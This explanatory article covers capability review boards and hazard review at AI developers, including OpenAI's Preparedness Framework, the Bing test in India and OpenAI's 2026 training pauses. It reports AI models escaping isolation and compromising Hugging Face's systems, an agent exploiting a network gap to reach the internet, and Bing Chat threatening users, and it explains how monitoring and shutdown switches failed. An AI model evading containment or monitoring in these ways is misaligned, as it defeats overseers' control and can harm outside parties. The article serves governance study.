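# Capability review boards and hazard-specific review at AI developers

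## What capability review boards are and what they are meant to prevent

A capability review board is a standing group that examines evidence about what an AI model can do, then advises on or decides whether its developer may train it further, use it or release it. Several companies that build the most capable models run such a board, usually alongside separate reviews for biological, cyber and other dangers.

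OpenAI faced a typical decision of this kind in August 2026, when it had to determine whether to release its new model Astra, to whom, and with which abilities withheld. Its latest internal tests suggested large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, further tests had confirmed that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover security flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of hardened systems, with no human directing it along the way. People who defend networks want that skill as much as attackers do.

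A capability threshold is a written description of an ability. Once a model has that ability, the developer must add safeguards or stop. Astra's thresholds came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, where "severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level significantly increases existing dangers, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model introduces an unprecedented kind of danger, so safeguards must also be in place during development. For Critical cyber capability, the 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

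Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance that a capability causes harm, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and a company accepts it when it approves a release. The company can reduce this risk through staged or restricted access, which means releasing a model to a limited group, or with some abilities withheld, before or instead of general release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

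Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, also needs review, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is a hazard on the company's own network before any customer sees it. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both that breach and the Astra results as signs of growing risk.

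### Many names, one short history

"Capability board" and "hazard-review lane" are not standard terms, and bodies with the same functions have many titles, so a title is a poor guide to what a body does. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders who review the evidence and make recommendations to management, while the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists older, related bodies. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership on AI. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee formally oversees a human rights policy, but it also played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but about content on Facebook and Instagram. Terms also vary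 for hazard reviews, which each cover one kind of danger with their own experts, tests and thresholds. OpenAI organises its reviews by "Tracked Categories" and Google DeepMind by "Critical Capability Levels".

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Written company policies followed in 2023, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI (2023) issued its first Preparedness Framework in December and created the SAG with it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.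 California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, and a European code of practice sets similar expectations. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets both. Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect in February 2026, and in August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which, Axios noted, dated from 2023.

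### What can go wrong without a review

The people who built a model know it best, but they also have a stake in releasing it, which is the most obvious reason for a company to give the release decision to someone else. Schuett and colleagues point to commercial pressure as an incentive to cut corners, and recall that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A board helps only if the people with the stake cannot bypass it. Axon, a company that sells tasers and other police technology, had an AI ethics board for three years. It then announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

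A general committee also lacks the expertise to assess some dangers. Specialists in the field developed OpenAI's biological tests, which cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Nuclear risks are even harder to assess, because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so a company cannot study them fully outside a classified setting. Specialists alone are not enough either because, as OpenAI observes, an expert on the hazard may know little about AI. Developers therefore usually have specialists produce the evidence on each hazard and a mixed group weigh it.

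A hazard can also be missed because no team is responsible for it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. According to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's policy covered harmful manipulation. A year later OpenAI listed harmful manipulation too, but in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it had written for regulators. That document acknowledges that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. Someone was always responsible for persuasion, though not always the same team, and each such move could leave a hazard with no team responsible for it. Reorganisations carry the same risk. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this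 and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. If the newspaper was right, it matters who took over each of the team's hazards.

Review boards are also meant to prevent companies from making decisions without recording the reasons. If a company approves a release because a safeguard seemed strong, and the safeguard later fails, staff need a record of that reasoning to judge whether the approval was reasonable or careless, and to find other releases that relied on the same safeguard. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary.

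Disclosure makes all these mistakes more serious, because some disclosures can't be undone. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a paper or a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with suitable hardware run the model) once strangers have copies. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, a magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

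### The unilateralist's curse

The case is instructive because the magazine's staff were not after money or power. Several parties could have released the information, and only one of them had to think release was a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on an honest but fallible estimate of the step's value, the group takes harmful steps too often because the most optimistic member decides for all.

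The arithmetic is short. Let *N* actors each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, and let their errors be independent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five actors and *p* = 10%, the chance of the harmful release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, even though each actor is right nine times out of ten. With ten actors, it is 65%.

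In the model, *p* is the chance that an actor overestimates a harmful release enough to proceed with it. Each actor's estimate is the true value of the release, *V\**, plus a random error, and the actor proceeds if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of proceeding by mistake. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about one half. (The 10% in the example corresponds to a true value of roughly −1.28.) The actors are not selfish, and their estimates are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to be too low as too high. Mistaken releases happen because the actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome. A larger group usually has a more accurate average estimate, but its highest estimate tends to be further above the true value. In auctions this effect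 is called the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has probably overpaid.

The weakest assumption here is that the companies' errors are independent. Five companies that rely on the same flawed test will tend to be wrong together. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 10% however many companies there were. Real cases lie somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Suppose a flaw in a shared test misleads all five companies at once 5% of the time, and independent mistakes make up the rest of each company's 10% error rate. The chance that at least one company makes a mistaken release is then about 27.5%.

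The formula also overstates the danger when actors watch one another. An actor who sees that four capable peers have held back gains evidence about whether the release is wise. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the original paper, whose naive actors ignore what others do, to cover this case. Bostrom and colleagues show that actors who understand their situation can protect the group without communicating, by proceeding only if their estimate of the release's value exceeds zero by some margin. Under their assumptions, with a standard deviation of 1 for both true values and errors, two actors should each proceed only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do this reliably in practice.

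Their more practical remedy is to let the group decide, with members free to disagree but bound to comply. A board inside a company does roughly this. Even letting one designated person decide cuts the five-actor risk from 41% to 10%, and a majority vote among the five cuts it to below 1% if their errors are independent. In the example with the shared flawed test, the vote is still wrong just over 5% of the time, because voting cannot correct an error that all the voters share. This suggests that a board needs evidence from outside the team's own test suite more than it needs extra members. Giving every member a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will block it.

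*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action needs curbing. It builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now recognise as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the American war in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness did them good. Neither reply settles the historical question. The objection is stronger for a leak that exposes a government than for instructions that help build a weapon, and a company can partly meet it by giving dissenting staff a protected way to raise concerns.

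A company's review board also does not address the unilateralist's curse among companies. Even if five developers all have excellent internal procedures, the most optimistic one can still release first. That release can then weaken safeguards elsewhere, because OpenAI reserves the right, under stated conditions, to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which presents an earlier version of the argument, recommended building institutions that make such situations rarer.

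### The path of a decision

Titles vary, but a decision tends to follow much the same route. A review may be triggered by a new model, a jump in test scores, a plan to publish weights, or a finding that a researcher wants to publish. Staff sort the matter by hazard and send each one to people with the relevant expertise, such as cyber specialists for a possible cyber danger, so one model may enter several reviews at once. Reviewers gather evidence on what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. The board considers the results together, asks for more tests if the evidence is thin, and recommends approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Someone with authority, often the chief executive rather than the board, then decides and accepts the residual risk. A higher body should be able to hear an appeal or reverse the decision. At OpenAI, the board of directors may do so. The final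 step is a record, which should contain the evidence, the reasoning and any known gaps, because the next review of the same model will start from it.

Models are usually reviewed more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It is less definite about who conducts the review, and states that the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "may" review the resulting determinations.

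## What triggers a review, from training to release

A review board can assess only the models sent to it, so a developer needs a rule for which models to send and when. OpenAI's rule and the one it agreed with Microsoft both centred on deployment, when people start using a model for real work. The model that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 was one OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the following months and has since moved some of its checks to earlier stages.

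### Which models OpenAI's framework covers

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, and the residual risk. OpenAI noted that this reporting scheme is similar to the one in Anthropic's RSP. The exception saves work because OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next. Before any review begins, staff must therefore judge how capable the model might be and whether an existing report still covers its risks.

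OpenAI's four examples of what the rule covers include every frontier model, meaning one of its most capable, that it plans to release. They also include agentic systems, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to work through a long task, if they substantially extend what AI can do. The rule covers such systems even if only OpenAI's employees will ever use them.

An existing model can need a new review even if the model itself hasn't changed. The old reports may no longer apply if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), publishes its weights or adds a significant feature. A model that refuses dangerous requests on OpenAI's servers may stop refusing if someone outside the company gets the weights and retrains it, so OpenAI's testers are supposed to try fine-tuning a model themselves if the company intends to release its weights.

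The remaining example is an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one that learns to imitate a larger one), that turns out to be unexpectedly strong. OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one that stayed below the High threshold. It runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, which could detect the jump in capability, but if staff judge an update too minor for the framework, it may never go through those tests. The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but someone first has to have doubts and raise them.

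When safeguards become compulsory also depends on the hazard. A model with High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model with High cyber capability needs those too, as well as safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model able to work alone for long periods and get past monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

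For AI self-improvement, High capability requires only security controls. A model reaches that level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Both the benefit and the danger start when staff begin using the model, so a review at release comes late. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released externally at the High level, and that the company had already used it internally with controls similar to those for customers.

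OpenAI was less definite about models still in development. If its forecasts suggested that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it would apply the framework to a suitable checkpoint (a saved version of the partly trained model). It required safeguards during development for models that had reached Critical capability and for those it expected to reach it. The SAG could choose when to ask for deeper tests. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It announced the rewrite only in August 2026, the month it first warned about Astra.

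A review can also reopen after release. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check that evidence and reconsider whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the Bing test in India

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so the two companies needed a shared rule for when a model was ready for release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government in October 2023 that they had jointly defined capability thresholds, which triggered a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", such as its use in a product. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board did the review. They set up the board in 2021, expecting to need a thorough safety check before release, although no regulator had yet asked for one. Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4,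 had gone through the process.

Teams prepared detailed files for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including adversarial testing and third-party evaluations where appropriate. The review also included "capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model inside a finished product, where engineers could add more safeguards and measure whether they worked.

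The joint review mattered because most teams at Microsoft could not examine the models directly. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Lokmat Times said that only a few teams had access to the code and weights, so the others presumably had to trust what those teams found.

Microsoft presented Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran partly on GPT-4, as an example of careful practice. It described extensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) with OpenAI, followed by many rounds of product testing before a "limited release preview". But members of the public had encountered the chatbot months earlier. Soon after the launch, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing it publicly in November under the name "Sidney", and that similar problems were already evident then. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew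 the Bing bot was a little weird* reported tests in India and Indonesia.

The Decoder described Bing Chat threatening users and telling them about its consciousness. After the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, and its 2023 statement lists such limits among Bing Chat's safeguards. If the earlier reports are right, the public trial had produced relevant evidence before the wider launch, but Microsoft acted on it only afterwards.

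More than three years later, the trial led to an allegation that Microsoft had bypassed the board. On 7 April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the journalists found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the users' knowledge. Microsoft reportedly ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* suggested that the episode may have contributed to the sudden removal of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who later returned. It also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

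The public trial and the complaints about it are better documented than the claim that Microsoft skipped the board. News outlets reported the first two at the time, long before the dispute over the board, while the claim rests on *The New Yorker*'s sources. Skipping the board would have broken the rule only if a trial with real users in one country counts as a first release or a downstream deployment. It seems to count under Microsoft's published wording, but that wording dates from almost a year after the trial, and the companies may have used a different rule in 2022.

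A team can delay any review that starts at release by calling the launch a test and saying that the review comes later. A faulty chatbot affects people the same way whether its launch is called a test or a release. If *The New Yorker*'s account is accurate, the episode also showed a practical limit on joint review, because OpenAI could object but Microsoft ran the search engine and could switch the model on.

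### A breach during testing

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the kind of test that gives a review board its evidence. No customer was involved. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, but they circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the company's systems, along with parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

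OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that it could test their cyber abilities fully. The practice follows from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wants its capability tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so testers use the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. This is sensible for measurement, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to try. But a model under test can then be more dangerous than the version customers receive. The July test was itself hazardous and needed its own safety review before it began.

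*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds detail from OpenAI's report on the incident. The main model was an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. An internal service that the agents had been misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

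OpenAI's coverage rule fits such a model badly. The rule covers frontier models that the company plans to release, and it did not plan to release this one, so a review scheduled for release would never have happened. The model might have qualified as an internal agent that extended the frontier, but a model undergoing a test is arguably not deployed to anyone, even inside the company. OpenAI could have chosen to review a checkpoint, but only if someone had already forecast a severe risk during development.

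Monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a section on safeguard coverage in internal evaluations in its discussion of causes. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors all internal use where a frontier model can operate tools. The change suggests that in July OpenAI relied too heavily on isolation and did too little to monitor what its models did in the isolated environments.

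OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published independent reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. The article also reports that METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run under the company's agreements with outside evaluators.

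In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. It proposed to help write technical standards for that phase but did not seek to impose requirements on developers.

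### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing down its AI training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores that are used to adjust its later behaviour. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

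OpenAI's largest planned frontier training run was still on hold when the announcement came out. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The two-week pause applied only to models intended for deployment, so it was narrower than some headlines implied. By that description, it would not have stopped reinforcement learning on a research model like the one behind the July breach.

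A second incident followed within weeks, on 20 September. An agent in a training run was working on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. In the safety case it relied on for this training, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's report, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

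The model reached the internet. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. The run then continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV Profit reports that an automatic safety switch failed, so staff had to shut the run down by hand. The safety case had covered detection, which took much less time than stopping the run.

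OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that, before restarting, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then carry out further red-teaming. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months.

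The stop lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. The wider pause was probably a little shorter, since OpenAI decided to stop the affected run first and everything else later, according to its September report. During the break, engineers investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of the system.

OpenAI began both pauses mainly in response to what its models had done, and in August also in response to what Astra might be able to do. Neither pause began because a model had crossed a capability threshold in a scheduled review before release. With a capability threshold, staff can detect a problem before anything goes wrong, but only in the abilities they thought to measure. An incident can reveal a failure that nobody had thought of, though by then it has already happened once. A developer needs to treat both as reasons for review, and it needs someone with the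 authority to stop a run when either occurs.

At the end of September, OpenAI moved towards a routine check during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The decision to keep training would trigger a review even if nothing had gone wrong. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to make the practices formal.

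The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI guidelines under which priority alerts would call a member of staff and automatically pause the affected run before it led to harm, without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI also recommended tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test and setting limits beyond which work could not proceed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it tracks signs of misaligned behaviour throughout a training run and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify the run.

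OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, so Anthropic's delay came earlier in development than OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning.

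### Three stages and the reviews between them

OpenAI published the three-stage scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The safety review between stages must assess both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may halt training or hold back a release. The company relies on different protections at each stage, partly because it has less reason to trust a model's behaviour early on.

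| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for everyday work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

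Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Classifiers are separate programs that check requests or actions and block dangerous ones.

In the research stage, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the internet and uses its own strongest models to search for ways out of that isolation. It keeps tight control at this point because the models have not yet had the safety training and reviews that precede a release, and they carry out huge numbers of actions that nobody inspects one by one. Researchers may also run them at a larger scale than ordinary customers do. In one project, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

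OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This is not directly comparable to the delay of two and a half hours in September, which was measured from an alert and included the time staff took to respond. OpenAI also describes an automatic stop for a model that reaches the internet, which addresses the delay more directly because it does not wait for a human decision. The automatic switch in September failed, however, so the value of this one depends on whether it works.

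Internal deployment begins when employees can use a model outside the isolated research systems, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure, so a misaligned action could directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

Before that step, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in similar situations. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers it uses for the public, and it generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on a feature that checks potentially risky actions. It monitors all use of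 frontier models at this stage, especially for attempts to send confidential information out of the company.

The review before external deployment can draw on evidence from the model's internal use. For its most capable models, OpenAI reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during that use and checks whether the model's underlying behaviour has changed. It also runs more safety evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and brings in outside testers. Internal use gives reviewers a record of how the model behaves in ordinary work before outside users depend on it, which the Deployment Safety Board's release-based trigger did not guarantee.

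Review continues after release. OpenAI says that it investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and that any employee may nominate an incident for public disclosure. If staff disagree about whether to disclose an incident, the SAG decides. The company admits that demanding stronger evidence about behaviour throughout training will slow its releases, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

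The scheme still leaves a gap where the July breach occurred. Its reviews take place between stages, and research is the first stage, so a dangerous test on a research model could happen before either review. OpenAI would be relying on isolation and monitoring to prevent a repeat. Both are stronger than they were, but a weakness in the isolation led to the September incident even after the company had hardened its research systems. The September guidelines would help close the gap if OpenAI made safety documentation compulsory during training, but they cover reinforcement learning runs, and the July breach happened during an evaluation.

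OpenAI has since proposed a common rule for the whole industry that would apply during development. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the standard formula is

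perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Staff can calculate this while a model is still in pre-training, without giving it tools or asking it to attack anything, which makes it attractive as an early trigger.

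Perplexity is less reliable as a measure of danger. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and it wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Those additions are essential because a model that gained a dangerous ability after pre-training could pass a perplexity test without triggering a review.

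## How hazards are sorted into separate reviews

Once a review begins, staff must decide which dangers to look for, and a test for one danger is often useless for another. A company needs biologists and volunteers at laboratory benches to learn whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen. Engineers can learn whether the model can break into a computer network by building one and letting it try. Neither exercise would show whether the model performs worse in tests than in real use.

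### Why one test cannot serve every danger

Developers use more demanding tests only when simpler ones aren't enough. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common practice as seen by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The simplest method it describes is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, which takes days. If the new model is too strong for the comparison to be reassuring, staff can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm. For example, laboratory technique may be a bottleneck for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. This test takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying.

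The most realistic method simulates a large part of an attack. Researchers might ask novices to carry out simulated versions of the main laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without, and measure the model's "uplift", which is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

Such studies need many people. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. A real rise from 10% to 25% would matter a great deal, but if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 100 novices in each group. A small study that finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these studies periodically rather than for every model.

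Hazards also differ in when they need review. A criminal with few resources can misuse a model only once it is widely available, so a developer can assess that danger close to release. A model could do harm during development if it acts on its own, deceives its testers, or if a capable adversary steals it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls a hazard a Tracked Category if it measures the hazard for every deployment its Preparedness Framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. The framework's 2025 version has five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's policy. A hazard must meet all of them:

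1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario ends in harm that meets the framework's definition of "severe".
4. Net new: without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
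5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could stop it once the triggering outcome has occurred.

Biological weapons meet the criteria for a separate review. A novice could use a model to produce a known pathogen in a laboratory and release it, which the novice could not have done with the tools available in 2021. Specialists can test how much a model helps at each stage. An outbreak could kill thousands, and nobody can recall a transmissible pathogen once it is spreading.

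Nuclear weapons do not meet all of OpenAI's criteria, although the company expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. OpenAI does not say which criterion they miss, but its reasons suggest the problem is mainly measurability, because much of the expertise is classified. It is also less plausible that a chatbot would help someone make a nuclear bomb than a pathogen, because a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment.

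The date in the "net new" criterion gives OpenAI a fixed baseline. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, almost every release would look like a small step, even if the steps together were enough to help someone build a weapon.

The measurability requirement is harder to defend. It can let a company take less care with a hazard because the company understands that hazard less. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, the Research Categories, for hazards that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. The company commits to developing threat models (descriptions of how the harm could happen) and tests for these hazards, and the SAG considers whether the findings justify a change in practice. Research Categories have no High and Critical thresholds of their own, so staff have more discretion over when to act.

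### Biological and chemical weapons

A model reaches High when it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of 2021's tools. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the deadliest and most transmissible agents on the American health authorities' list. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

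Biologists and chemists have to write the tests and judge the answers. OpenAI tests both what the model knows and whether it can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online. The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The company also now has a research leader for biology and chemistry.

OpenAI prioritizes biology because its worst cases are deadlier than those of chemistry, and it uses the biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This saves effort, but a model with unusual skill in chemistry and ordinary skill in biology could score too low.

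Companies also disagree about whose abilities matter, and the policies that METR compared in December 2025 differ enough that they would require very different tests. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. Anthropic and OpenAI at the time both had thresholds for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic had a higher one for moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. A trial with undergraduates might help to show how much a model helps novices. It would provide little evidence about a government laboratory, where the staff already know the basics and the model could help only by speeding up or redesigning their work.

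Model size is a poor way to decide which models need these reviews. Some developers let models trained with little computing power skip the full assessment, but the Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, also says in its policy that it must learn to handle biological design tools.

### Cyberattacks

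High cyber capability means a model removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws useful to an attacker. Astra reached Critical because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. A model could also reach Critical by devising and carrying out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal.

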